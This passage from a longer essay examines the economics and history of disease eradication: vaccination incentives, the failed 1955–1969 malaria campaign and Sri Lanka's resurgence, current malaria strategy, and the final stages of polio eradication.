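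A highly contagious disease may be both harder to eradicate and more worth eradicating. A high R0 raises the immunity threshold, which is usually a reason to doubt that eradication makes sense, but Barrett (2003) points out that it also raises the damage from leaving the disease alone. In his model, the second effect is larger whenever elimination would not already pay for itself through the infections it prevents each year.

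### Why demand for vaccination falls as a disease becomes rare

In the example, the best permanent level of vaccination was 70%. If people had to decide for themselves and pay the $10 for vaccination, coverage would stop at 40%. At that level, an unvaccinated person faces a 10% chance of an infection costing $100, an expected loss of $10. Anyone who gets vaccinated after that pays more than the protection is worth to them. Their vaccination would also protect other people, but they receive nothing for that.

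Geoffard and Philipson turned this observation into a general argument in a 1997 paper on private and public vaccination. Philipson (1999) explains the argument in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*. People will pay more for a vaccine when the disease is common, because their risk of infection is higher. As vaccination makes the disease rarer, demand falls, and it reaches zero while some infection remains. New children are born without immunity, and fewer of them get the vaccine. If R0 is above 1, the disease eventually spreads again. Private demand therefore cannot eradicate the disease at any positive price. This holds whether one company sells the vaccine or many compete, and whether or not buyers look ahead.

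People's response to risk also makes the usual remedies less effective. In the example, a subsidy that halved the cost of vaccination to $5 would raise coverage from 40% to 60%. To reach 80%, the cost to the individual would have to fall to zero, so people would need compensation for their time and the risk of side effects as well as a free vaccine.

Partial compulsion may achieve even less. Suppose the government vaccinates a randomly chosen 30% of the population. This lowers the risk to everyone else, so only another 10% choose to pay for vaccination, and total coverage is still 40%. Real people do not calculate this finely, and the offset is unlikely to be complete, but even a partial offset makes the last stage of a campaign harder than the first.

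Paying people to take part is one way around the problem. In a randomised experiment in rural Nicaragua, cash payments to mothers raised vaccination coverage to 95%, with particularly large effects among children whom ordinary services struggled to reach.

Philipson cites the San Francisco Men's Health Study, which followed unmarried men between 1983 and 1992, as evidence of how strongly people respond to risk. As HIV became more common among the men, the rate at which uninfected men caught it fell, which would be expected if they were taking more precautions. But Philipson acknowledges that differences between the men could produce the same pattern, because those at the greatest risk may have caught the virus first. The study also concerned sexual behaviour, so it provides only indirect evidence about vaccines.

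A company with a monopoly on a vaccine loses its market if it eradicates the disease, so it may earn more by charging a high price and leaving some people unprotected. A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, makes eradication worth more to society but also increases the monopolist's loss from it.

Future generations benefit most, but they cannot pay for vaccinations today. Philipson works out when the vaccination costs they avoid would be enough to cover a campaign. Suppose that without eradication a share D of each generation would go on buying the vaccine, and that eradication requires vaccinating every newborn for T years. The future savings exceed the cost of the campaign if:

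D > e^(rT) − 1

If half of each generation would otherwise buy the vaccine, the campaign pays for itself as long as it takes less than about eight years at a discount rate of 5%, or 20 years at 2%. This test is demanding because it ignores the illness the campaign prevents. A government could borrow to fund the campaign and let later taxpayers repay the debt.

Eradicating smallpox saved more each year than the entire campaign had cost, so many of the people who paid for it were also better off. This does not fit Philipson's claim that eradication is never optimal for the people alive at the time, because the last vaccinations cost them more than the remaining disease does. The claim may be true of a slow campaign.

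### How one country can block eradication

Governments face a similar problem, because eradication fails if the disease survives in any country. The outcome therefore depends on the country that does least. Barrett analyses this with game theory, since each country's best choice depends on what the others do. He distinguishes four situations according to the costs and benefits of eliminating the disease.

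| Costs and benefits | What countries do when each follows its own interest |
|---|---|
| Eradication costs the world more than it saves | They control the disease |
| Elimination pays for every country, whatever the others do | They all eliminate it, and the disease disappears |
| Elimination pays for each country only if all the others eliminate too | Either all control it or all eliminate it |
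| The world would gain, but elimination does not pay for the last country | The last country holds out |

Eliminating a disease may be worth the cost to a country only if every other country does the same, because a country that eliminates it alone must keep vaccinating against imported cases. If all the others have eliminated the disease, the last country's effort eradicates it and vaccination can stop. Economists call this a coordination game. Each government wants to eliminate the disease as long as it trusts the others to do so, so a credible joint plan may be enough to achieve eradication.

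Eradication can be worthwhile for the world but not for the last country that has to eliminate the disease. Suppose that nine out of ten countries have eliminated a disease, and the tenth would have to spend $50 million to do so. Success would save the tenth country $30 million and each of the others $20 million. The world would save $210 million for $50 million, but the tenth country would lose $20 million. Success elsewhere also weakens the last country's incentive to act, because fewer infections arrive from abroad and the disease becomes less of a problem there just when its cooperation matters most.

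The two obvious solutions are to force the last country to act or to pay it to. WHO cannot force a country to act, because its constitution allows it to adopt regulations against the international spread of disease but not to punish governments that ignore them. It relies on persuasion and sometimes publicly names countries that fall behind.

Payment is more promising, and Barrett sees it as eradication's second advantage over control. A rich country that is already free of a disease gains little by helping a poor country control it, so its money is essentially aid. If the same money completes an eradication campaign, the rich country can stop vaccinating its own people. Barrett calculates that the United States gained about 50 times the total international funding for smallpox eradication, so it would have gained far more than it spent even if it had provided all of that funding itself.

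A government can fail to act on a strong national interest in eradication, and the money for this campaign was slow to arrive. Barrett suggests that the United States may have held back because it hoped others would contribute, or thought they should. The benefits within each country were also spread thinly across the population, so nobody had much reason to lobby for the campaign.

Barrett was less optimistic in 2003, when he concluded that eradication will generally require strong international institutions. The difference comes largely from his assumptions. In 2003 he modelled all countries as identical and left out payments between them, whereas in 2004 he emphasised that some countries are rich enough, and gain enough, to pay for others. The later account is closer to how eradication campaigns have worked.

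But payment solves the problem only if cost is the obstacle. India had plenty to gain from ending smallpox and had tried before the global campaign. According to Barrett, it failed because it lacked technical and managerial expertise, so it needed help rather than a stronger incentive. Elsewhere, a government may have lost control of part of its territory, or its citizens may distrust the vaccinators. Outside funding may help there, but it cannot guarantee success.

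### What economic studies have found

*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviewed the economic literature published between 1980 and early 2013. The search found 690 articles, but only 43 studies met the review's criteria, including a few found through reference lists. Many of the 43 estimated only a programme's cost. Those that compared costs and benefits reached quite different conclusions for different diseases.

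| Disease | Finding |
|---|---|
| Guinea worm | The global campaign earned a 29% return through farm work that people were no longer too ill to do |
| Measles in Latin America and the Caribbean | Elimination cost an extra $244 million, saved $208 million in treatment and prevented deaths at about $15,000 each |
| Measles in the United States | Worldwide eradication would save the country $45 million a year |
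| Lymphatic filariasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms | Over ten years, control was more cost-effective than elimination |
| Malaria in eight countries | The probability that elimination would save money over 50 years ranged from 0% to 42% |

The polio models in the review, including *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007), favoured eradication.

The malaria result measures only whether elimination would save governments money. It omits most of the damage, d, so it doesn't show whether elimination was worthwhile. In the original break-even example, setting d to zero would reduce the dividend from 1,800 to 600 and raise the break-even probability from 40% to 100%. Malaria elimination also leaves a substantial guard cost as long as travellers keep bringing the parasite back. Sicuri and colleagues conclude that elimination may not pay for itself, but that its health benefits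 could still justify it.

The filariasis study found that curing the last few infected people was expensive and added little to total health. This counts against the idea that high control is never best. But the study used a ten-year horizon, which excludes most of the expected benefit of eradication. At a discount rate of 5%, 61% of the value of a permanent saving comes after the first ten years.

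The case for eradication also depends on whose costs a study includes. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* compared policies for river blindness in Africa from 2013 to 2045. The donated drug ivermectin and the unpaid time of community volunteers would be worth $3.7 billion under continued control, $2.2 billion under elimination and $2.1 billion under eradication. These amounts are six times the financial costs under control and three times those under the other two policies, which implies cash spending of roughly $0.6 billion under control and $0.7 billion under elimination or eradication. A finance ministry that looked only at its own budget would therefore see little reason to switch from control, even though drug donors and volunteers would save a great deal.

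The damage from a disease is hard to value even when researchers try to include it. Several studies in the review compared people who grew up before and after malaria campaigns, in places where the disease had been common and places where it had been rare. In Uganda's Kigezi district, the campaign improved schooling and incomes. In India, researchers found at most a modest rise in income for men and no improvement for women. In Colombia, eliminating *Plasmodium vivax* did more for education and income than eliminating *Plasmodium falciparum*, although an estimate based only on deaths would have been higher for *falciparum*, which kills more people.

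None of the reviewed studies combined costs, benefits, the incentives of different countries and the distribution of the gains. Articles in public health journals tended to count savings on treatment, while those in economics journals looked at household or national income. The reviewers found no analysis of whether a campaign should begin where transmission is most intense. They also noted wider effects on health systems, which are hard to include in an economic analysis.

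Only one article dealt with equity, even though the diseases that governments try to eliminate are concentrated among the poor. Success should therefore help the poor most, but a campaign may begin in richer areas where the work is easier. If it then fails, the people with the greatest need may have gained the least. This loss would be part of F in the break-even formula, but a dollar total would not show who bore it.

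Later work has started to deal more explicitly with the chance of failure. Antillon, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Economic evaluation of disease elimination*, noted that nobody had yet combined uncertainty, cost-effectiveness and elimination in one framework. They start with the most cost-effective strategy for preventing illness, then calculate what it would cost to switch to one with a better chance of achieving elimination. They tested the method on sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, in three settings. Donors and health ministries can use it to see how much a higher chance of elimination costs and decide whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

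## The malaria eradication campaign and the cost of a failed attempt

The World Health Assembly voted in 1955 to eradicate malaria. Critics objected that nobody properly understood what the campaign would cost, or what would happen to people who lost their immunity if it had to stop halfway. The Global Malaria Eradication Programme ran until 1969 and fell far short of its goal, leaving behind the kind of extra harm that F represents in the break-even formula. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) traces the programme's history from the first trials of the insecticide DDT to the return to control in the 1970s.

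### Why spraying walls cuts transmission

*Anopheles* mosquitoes spread malaria parasites from person to person when they bite. The parasite needs about ten days to develop inside a mosquito before it can infect another person, and many mosquitoes die sooner. Many species rest on indoor walls after feeding. If the walls are coated with a long-lasting insecticide, a mosquito risks death after every meal it takes during those ten days.

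George Macdonald, a British malariologist, built this into a mathematical model in the 1950s. Suppose a share s of mosquitoes survives each day and the parasite takes n days to develop. A share sⁿ of mosquitoes then lives long enough to become infectious, and these survive for a further 1/(−ln s) days on average. Multiplying the two gives the average number of infectious days per mosquito:

sⁿ/(−ln s)

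R0 is proportional to this quantity and to the number of mosquitoes per person. If 10% of mosquitoes die each day, 35% survive ten days and then live another 9.5 days on average, which gives 3.3 infectious days per mosquito. If spraying raises daily deaths to 20%, only 11% survive ten days and then live another 4.5 days on average, which gives about 0.5 infectious days per mosquito. R0 falls by a factor of almost seven, even if enough new mosquitoes hatch to keep their numbers constant. Halving the number of mosquitoes by draining breeding sites would only halve R0.

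Spraying on this scale would end transmission in a place with an R0 of 5, but where R0 is 100, as it can be in tropical Africa, each case would still lead to about 15 others.

Before DDT, health workers sprayed houses with pyrethrum, a plant extract, but had to respray them every week. DDT needed only one or two applications a year, so spray teams could cover large rural areas. Trials in the late 1940s and early 1950s showed that spraying could stop transmission and that malaria did not necessarily return when the spraying ended.

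### The race against resistance

In 1951 mosquitoes in Greece became the first malaria carriers known to have developed resistance to DDT. Farmers and householders were using the insecticide too, which raised its price and exposed still more insects to it. Advocates of eradication argued that the world should act while DDT, its best weapon, still worked. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) explains that planners concluded from the Greek experience that five years would be enough to interrupt transmission, and that longer spraying would increase the risk of resistance.

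The possibility that DDT would stop working changed the usual comparison between eradication and perpetual control. If it did, countries could not keep spraying forever at the same cost. But this possibility also made an eradication attempt riskier, because any country that took longer than planned might be left with a failing insecticide and no alternative.

Supporters also argued that eradication would cost less than control in the long run. The American malariologist Paul Russell made a political argument, warning that malaria could "predispose a community to infection with political germs", a reference to communism. In 1957 President Eisenhower told the US Congress to expect eradication within five years, according to *Researchers' perceptions of malaria eradication*.

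A WHO expert committee designed the programme in 1956. Each country was to go through four phases.

| Phase | Main work | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up a national eradication service | When full-coverage spraying could begin |
| Attack | Spray the inside of every house in malarious areas, for about four years | When surveys found no infected infants and fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, a limit later lowered to 0.1 |
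| Consolidation | Stop spraying, then find and treat the remaining cases before they spread | After three years without an indigenous case |
| Maintenance | Hand over to the general health service, which watches for imported cases | When malaria was gone from the whole world |

Infants mattered because an infected baby must have caught malaria recently, whereas an adult might have carried the parasite for years.

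The attack phase relied on a method that many countries had already used, but Nájera and colleagues write that nobody had a clear idea of how to organise a surveillance system for the consolidation phase that could detect the last cases. The committee at first advised teams to search harder as the number of cases became manageable. Campaign managers found this too vague and asked for figures. They then used the figures as automatic triggers for moving to the next phase, although the committee had told them to consider local conditions as well.

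The programme also left out most of what malariologists had done before. Draining marshes and preventing bites came to seem like distractions from eradication, and at first planners thought even antimalarial drugs were unnecessary. International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and method. A regional director of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told its board that control and eradication differed like "night and day" and called control "a primitive technique".

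### Where the campaign worked and where nobody tried it

By 1970 WHO had registered Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Jamaica and the United States as free of malaria, and it added Cuba, Portugal, Yugoslavia and Mauritius in 1973. According to *The Global Health System*, the successful countries other than the islands were mostly relatively rich, but a few were poor countries with good health services and seasonal malaria.

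The campaign's contribution to this is uncertain. Nájera and colleagues note that the successful countries were not highly malarious, and that most of the area cleared already had a working control programme. Some of these countries would probably have eliminated malaria anyway as they grew richer, though perhaps later.

The campaign never began in most of tropical Africa. One of the main objections in 1955 was that nobody knew how to stop transmission there, and this was still true after the vote. From 1962 WHO promoted a "pre-eradication programme", chiefly for Africa, which was supposed to build basic health services first. But no one had worked out what the minimum services would be, and governments continued to set up health services mainly for financial and political reasons. WHO also supported some pilot projects.

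### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was one of the places where the plan should have worked. It is an island, and its main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, is a relatively poor carrier that usually rests indoors after feeding. Karunaweera and colleagues add that the postal service could deliver a blood sample from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within 24 hours. People also had good reason to cooperate. Cousins (2017), in *Sri Lankans vigilant after bidding farewell to malaria*, reports that an epidemic in 1934–35 infected a quarter of the population and killed 80,000 in seven months.

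Teams in Sri Lanka started spraying DDT in 1945 and were working nationwide by 1947. The government cut back the spraying in 1954 because cases had fallen, but had to restore it quickly when cases rose again. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* reports 91,990 cases in 1953 and 1,037 in 1958, when the country joined the eradication campaign.

Sri Lanka skipped the preparation phase because malaria was already under reasonable control. The dry zone, where most transmission occurred, went straight into the attack phase and the rest of the country into consolidation. A 1960 survey of a fifth of the island's infants found none infected. In 1963 health workers recorded 17 cases of malaria in the whole country, 11 of them caught abroad.

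That April the government stopped spraying, except around jungle. New cases appeared within months. Teams resumed spraying in the affected places, but cases kept rising, and a nationwide epidemic broke out in 1967–68. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* gives 537,700 registered cases for 1969. The number had grown from 17 in six years, doubling about every five months on average.

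*Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* blames complacent officials, who broke up many of the spray teams and made "a disastrous mistake". This is a little harsh on their decision to stop spraying, because 17 cases among about ten million people was fewer than 0.002 per 1,000, far below the plan's threshold for stopping. But spraying had not changed R0, so without DDT each case could again lead to more than one other.

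The campaign then depended on surveillance, which failed. Nájera and colleagues report that the surveillance system did not respond to four years of clear deterioration, from 1963 to 1967. Malariologists had also known for decades that Sri Lanka had periodic epidemics, so a few years with little malaria were weak evidence that the danger had passed.

Control reduced cases again after 1969, but epidemics returned in 1975, 1983, 1987, 1991–92 and 1999. The 1987 epidemic, with 680,000 cases, was larger than the one that ended the eradication attempt. During the 1980s the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* developed resistance to chloroquine, the standard drug, and new dams left pools downstream where mosquitoes could breed.

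Malaria cases in Sri Lanka began to fall steadily in 1999. The country adopted a new elimination plan in 2008 and extended it to the north and east after the civil war ended in 2009. The plan combined early diagnosis and treatment with selective mosquito control and rapid responses to outbreaks. In 2011 there were 124 indigenous cases, most of them among security forces working in the former war zone. The last indigenous case was in October 2012, and WHO certified the country as malaria-free in September 2016. Xinhua's *Sri Lanka marks decade as malaria-free country* (2026) reports that WHO has recognised the country for keeping that status for ten years.

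### Why the campaign failed

The dates of Sri Lanka's resurgence do not fit well with insecticide resistance as its cause, though the planners would have predicted that explanation. Researchers first found DDT-resistant mosquitoes there in 1969, after the epidemic had begun. Some resistance may have gone unnoticed earlier, but the resurgence followed the end of spraying so closely that resistance is not needed to explain it. Resistance did more to hinder the recovery than to cause the resurgence, and in 1977 Sri Lanka switched to another insecticide, malathion.

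Elsewhere resistance was a more direct obstacle. Scientists confirmed chloroquine resistance in 1960, after reports of treatment failures in Venezuela and Thailand. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided the insecticide, so spraying became less effective. Managers were slow to react to either problem. They paid little attention to the drug failures because they still expected spraying to stop transmission, and they did not acknowledge until the mid-1960s that some regions were "problem areas".

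There is stronger evidence that weak health systems contributed, because the campaign's gains were most fragile where surveillance had to take over from spraying. Nearly all the mainland countries that succeeded had a long history of malaria control, which had given them rural health services and people trained to investigate outbreaks. These countries also tended to be richer and to have less malaria, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their health services. Sri Lanka had better health services than many countries but still failed, which suggests that good services are not enough if nobody acts on what they find.

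Nájera and colleagues especially criticise the campaign's insistence on one method everywhere. The campaign replaced experienced malariologists with newly trained staff, partly because the experienced ones kept adapting the plan to local conditions. China instead relied on local health workers to find and treat cases, used mosquito control where it was needed, and eliminated malaria from most of its territory. This is good evidence that the WHO method was not the only one that could work, but weaker evidence that a more flexible campaign would have succeeded elsewhere, because few governments could organise communities as China's did.

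The campaign also lost its main funder in 1963, when the United States, which had provided more than 85% of the money in WHO's special malaria account, stopped contributing. WHO could then give less technical help, and progress slowed noticeably after 1966. But the campaign had lacked a method for tropical Africa from the beginning, so more money would at most have increased the number of countries that succeeded. Delays also contributed to the loss of funding, because donors had expected a short campaign and found its promise less believable with each delay.

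Nájera and colleagues base their conclusions on historical records and their own experience, which cannot separate causes that operated in the same years. Global eradication was impossible without a way to stop transmission in Africa, regardless of what happened to DDT or the budget. For countries that nearly succeeded and then lost ground, the best-supported explanation is poor surveillance after spraying ended.

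In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that some places could not eradicate malaria in the short term. It kept eradication as the ultimate goal and described control in those places as "a necessary and valid step" towards it. Malaria programmes had to return to control after being told for 14 years that it was primitive.

### What failure cost

The critics of 1955 had worried most about the loss of immunity. People who catch malaria repeatedly develop partial protection, mainly against severe illness, which fades once the infections stop. If a campaign suppresses malaria for several years and then collapses, adults who would once have had a mild fever can become seriously ill. The mechanism is well understood, but Nájera and colleagues don't estimate how many people the campaign harmed in this way. The campaign probably caused less loss of immunity than it could have, because it left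 out most of tropical Africa, where immunity was strongest. Sri Lanka is a poor test of this effect, since malaria came there in epidemics even before DDT and many people had little immunity to lose.

The evidence for the loss of expertise is stronger. Before the campaign, malariologists were field scientists who worked out why a particular place had malaria. The campaign turned them into managers of spraying operations and treated further research as unnecessary. Research funding shrank and fewer scientists trained in the subject, because malaria seemed about to disappear. The malariologist Ian McGregor later wrote that it took "10 years and a war" to reverse the trend. The war was in Vietnam, where drug-resistant malaria led the US Army to start a large research programme.

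By the 1970s many programmes had lost their professional staff but still employed large numbers of unionised sprayers, and so were poorly equipped to change course. Some went on spraying the best-protected areas to preserve past gains, which left less money for the places with the most malaria.

Donors also lost interest. UNICEF and other agencies moved their support to general health programmes once it was clear that eradication would not be quick. *The Global Health System* estimates that foreign governments gave $364 million for malaria control between 1975 and 1994, or less than $20 million a year. An economic crisis and higher insecticide prices made the funding shortage worse. In the mid-1970s, severe epidemics struck the Indian subcontinent and Turkey. Unusual weather contributed to these epidemics, so F should not include all of the damage.

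The malaria campaign's setbacks had some useful results. They encouraged the primary health care movement of the 1970s, which tried to build general services instead of separate programmes for each disease. The planners of the smallpox campaign also learned from the malaria campaign, so they worked through national health services, set out principles instead of detailed orders, and continued to do research.

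### Was it really a failure?

The campaign's defenders argue that it achieved more than its reputation suggests. It helped eliminate malaria permanently from much of southern Europe, the Caribbean and elsewhere, and millions of people have since grown up without the disease. *A sticky situation* links most of the contraction in malaria's range to the campaign or to other changes at the time, such as economic development, and emphasises how stable elimination has been.

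Even Sri Lanka was arguably better off than if it had never tried. It typically had about two million malaria cases a year in the 1940s, before DDT, and 537,700 in 1969, roughly a quarter as many. These figures are not strictly comparable, because health services did not register every case, but the difference is large. But most of the improvement came from spraying that began before the eradication campaign, and continued control might have preserved that improvement and avoided the epidemic.

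Compared with continued control, F may therefore have been negative in countries that eliminated malaria but would not have done so without the campaign, and positive where programmes collapsed after losing their staff and funds. A single verdict on the campaign hides this difference, as well as the position of tropical Africa, which benefited little but suffered from the later neglect of malaria research and control.

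### The argument since 2007

The Gates Foundation put eradication back on the agenda at a meeting it held in 2007, and WHO's Director-General soon endorsed the goal. Shah (2010), in *Assessing Strategy and Equity in the Elimination of Malaria*, objected that tools that can greatly reduce malaria may not be able to keep transmission at zero for long. He also feared that a focus on elimination could increase inequality, because countries close to elimination are the obvious candidates for the money, but most people dying of malaria live elsewhere.

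In 2016 WHO asked an advisory group to study whether malaria eradication was feasible and what it would cost. The group reported in August 2019 but did not set a date or estimate the total cost. WHO's *Malaria eradication* (2019) summarises the group's view that eradication is worth pursuing and would probably save millions of lives and billions of dollars, but that the world is far from achieving it with current tools. According to Devex's *Is it still too soon to assign an end date for malaria*, the group expected about 11 million people in Africa to be infected in 2050 even if countries used existing tools much more widely.

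Two weeks later, a commission organised by the medical journal The Lancet reached a different conclusion. Its report, *Malaria eradication within a generation* (Feachem, Chen and colleagues, 2019), called for eradication by 2050 and described it as "ambitious, achievable, and necessary". Richard Feachem, who co-chaired the commission, was also a member of the WHO group, as was Barrett, the economist who modelled the choice between eradication and control. The disagreement therefore cannot be explained simply by optimists not knowing the details.

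Both reports supported eradication and said it would take more than the tools and spending of the time. They differed over whether to set a date before the tools existed. A deadline can help raise money and persuade companies to develop new products, and without one governments may put off the work indefinitely. But donors may leave if the deadline passes without eradication, as they did after 1969. The 1955 planners at least had a technical reason to hurry, since they expected DDT to stop working. A 2050 target mainly serves to create commitment, so its value depends on whether governments respond.

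Malaria funding has so far been too low. In 2024 the world spent $3.9 billion on malaria, 42% of the $9.3 billion that WHO's strategy called for in 2025. International aid for all purposes fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025. This weakens the case for expecting eradication by 2050, although the commission had made its forecast conditional on sufficient funding.

WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that there were 282 million malaria cases worldwide in 2024, nine million more than in 2023, and 610,000 deaths. About 95% of the deaths were in WHO's African Region, and children under five accounted for three-quarters of those.

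| Measure | 2015 | 2024 | Target for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 people at risk | 59 | 64 | 18 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people at risk | 14.9 | 13.8 | 4.5 |

Resistance to insecticides and drugs is again a major problem. Most bed nets rely on pyrethroid insecticides. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers confirmed resistance to pyrethroids in 48 of the 53 countries that monitored it. They have also confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria treatments, in four African countries and suspect it in four more. *Anopheles stephensi*, an invasive mosquito that thrives in cities and resists many insecticides, has reached nine African countries.

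Malaria programmes now have more alternatives than in the 1960s. Newer nets that work better against insecticide-resistant mosquitoes made up 84% of those shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, compared with 10% in 2019. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that 24 countries had introduced malaria vaccines. The vaccines reduce illness and death but have not been shown to stop transmission where it is most intense.

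Under its current strategy, WHO aims to cut malaria cases and deaths per capita by at least 90% between 2015 and 2030, and to eliminate the disease in at least 35 more countries by 2030. Worldwide eradication is still the long-term goal, but WHO has not set a date for it.

Malaria is rising again in some countries that were close to eliminating it. allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that cases in Botswana rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, and deaths from two to 16. President Duma Boko called the increase a reminder that malaria can return quickly when prevention and surveillance lapse, which a review of past resurgences had also found. Cases have risen across southern Africa over the past two years, according to allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets* (2026).

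## Polio, Guinea worm and the difficulty of the last cases

Malaria is still too common for a global eradication campaign to be near its last stage. Polio has been at that stage since about 2000, and Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, since about 2010. The campaigns against these two diseases have cut annual cases of each by well over 99%, but neither campaign has finished, and both have missed several target dates.

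### Why the last cases cost the most

The costs of an eradication campaign fall little before the end, even as cases decline, because most of the money goes on protecting people who are not ill. Pakistan had reported 12 polio cases in 2026 by 4 December, and planned a third nationwide vaccination round of the year for more than 45 million children under five, or nearly four million for every case (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026). In the early 1990s the country had an estimated 20,000 cases a year (Outbreak News Today, *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus*, 2026), so a round of the same size would have meant about 2,000 children per case.

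The remaining cases are also in the most difficult places, because campaigns usually succeed first where roads are good, clinics work and parents trust the vaccinators. Four of Pakistan's 12 cases were in Bannu, a north-western district where poor security has kept vaccinators away from some children. Militants have killed many vaccinators and their police guards in Pakistan since 2012. In Afghanistan, the Taliban authorities stopped house-to-house vaccination in 2024, so teams had to ask parents to bring children to mosques and other meeting points.

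Cases also become harder to find. A doctor who has never seen polio may not think to test for it, and people in a village that has been free of Guinea worm for ten years have little reason to keep reporting rumours. A surveillance system that detects one case in ten will almost certainly detect an outbreak of 100 cases but will probably miss a single case.

### Polio from 1988 to 2026

Poliovirus spreads mainly when traces of an infected person's faeces reach someone else's mouth, and sometimes through contaminated food or water. According to WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)*, the virus multiplies in the intestine and can then invade the nervous system and cause paralysis. Only about one infection in 200 leads to permanent paralysis. Most infected children have no symptoms, but they still pass the virus on.

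The World Health Assembly voted in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. In 1988 there were an estimated 350,000 cases a year, and the virus was endemic in 125 countries. It is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Of the three types of wild virus, type 2 last appeared in 1999 and type 3 in 2012, so only type 1 remains.

The decline since then has been far from steady, as the yearly totals in *Polio Global update* (2026) show.

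| Year | Wild polio cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 |
| 2019 | 176 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | 52 |

In February 2026 the head of WHO reported a continuing decline but warned that progress was fragile (Bukhari, 2026, *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*). Cases then rose. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) put the global count at 48 on 24 October. Afghanistan accounted for 42 of these, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). The figure of 42 comes from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership of WHO, Rotary and other organisations that runs the campaign. Rahmati (2026), in *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026 Total Reaches 42*, cautioned that it needed verification. Pakistan had recorded 12 cases by early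 December, which together with Afghanistan's 42 makes a world total of at least 54, more than in 2025.

Xinhua's *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan for the cases. Returning families may well have carried the virus, and vaccinators can easily miss people on the move. But Pakistan's cases fell from 31 in 2025 to 12, so imported infections are unlikely to explain all of Afghanistan's. The end of house-to-house visits probably also left more unvaccinated children for an arriving virus to infect.

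### Silent infection

About one in every 200 polio infections paralyses a child, so the 52 cases in 2025 imply roughly 10,000 infections. By the time a child is paralysed, the virus may have passed through hundreds of others who did not look ill. Surveillance and containment therefore cannot stop polio the way they stopped smallpox.

It also means that an absence of cases can be misleading. The probability that N infections occur without paralysing anyone is:

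(1 − 1/200)^N

If one in 200 poliovirus infections causes paralysis, there is a 37% chance that 200 infections will produce no paralytic cases and a 5% chance that 600 will produce none. The virus can circulate unnoticed for even longer in a well-vaccinated population, because vaccinated children can sometimes carry it but very rarely become paralysed.

Nigeria shows how badly a country can misjudge its progress. WHO took it off the list of endemic countries in September 2015, after more than a year without a wild case. In August 2016 health workers found children paralysed by polio in Borno, a north-eastern state where the armed group Boko Haram controlled large areas. Poliovirus genes change at a fairly regular rate, so laboratories can estimate how long a strain has been spreading unseen by comparing it with older samples. The closest match to the Borno strain dated from 2011, so the virus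 had been circulating undetected for about five years.

Sewage sampling helps detect poliovirus because infected people shed it whether or not they feel ill. One sample can cover a whole neighbourhood. But the method works best in cities with sewers, and the virus often persists in rural places that have none.

### Outbreaks that begin with the vaccine

There are two main kinds of polio vaccine. The injected kind contains killed virus and cannot cause polio. It protects well against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from multiplying in the gut and spreading. The oral kind contains live, weakened virus. It is cheap, volunteers can give it as drops, and it produces strong immunity in the gut. Vaccinated children also pass the weakened virus to others, which immunises some children the vaccinators missed.

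The same property is dangerous where many children are unvaccinated. The weakened virus can keep spreading there, often for a year or more, and gradually recover its ability to paralyse. It is then called a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. These viruses now cause more paralysis than wild polio. A July edition of *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 448 cases from vaccine-derived type 2 in 2024 and 227 in 2025, more than four times as many as wild cases in each year. There were 65 in 2026 by late July.

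Such outbreaks also occur in richer countries. Humanitarian Web's *Circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus type 1* describes one in Israel, where laboratories found nine linked viruses in sewage from seven sites between February and July 2025, although nobody had reported a paralysed child.

The oral vaccine is essential to ending wild polio but has to be withdrawn before all polio can end. Withdrawal is risky because children born afterwards have little gut immunity. If any vaccine-derived virus is still circulating, the number of children it can infect will keep growing.

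Within about two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the oral polio vaccine, which contained all three types of the virus, with one that contained only types 1 and 3. Wild type 2 had been gone since 1999, but the type 2 part of the old vaccine caused most vaccine-derived outbreaks. Planners expected a few type 2 outbreaks in the first year or so after the switch, and kept a stockpile of type 2 vaccine to stop them.

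Instead, the outbreaks multiplied and spread across much of Africa and beyond. Some vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating at the time of the switch. Injected vaccine was supposed to provide backup protection, but manufacturers could not supply enough. Responses to outbreaks were often late or too small. The stockpiled vaccine stopped some outbreaks but started others, because it contained live type 2 virus and teams gave it to children with no immunity to that type.

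A draft evaluation commissioned by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative and released in 2024 called the switch "an unqualified failure". By its count, the outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,000 children and cost over a billion dollars to fight. Some of those children would have been paralysed anyway, since type 2 outbreaks also occurred before 2016, so the total overstates the effect of the switch. The evaluation's criticism of how planners prepared for the switch and responded afterwards is more convincing. They were right about the wild virus, but they stopped vaccinating against type 2 while another form of it survived.

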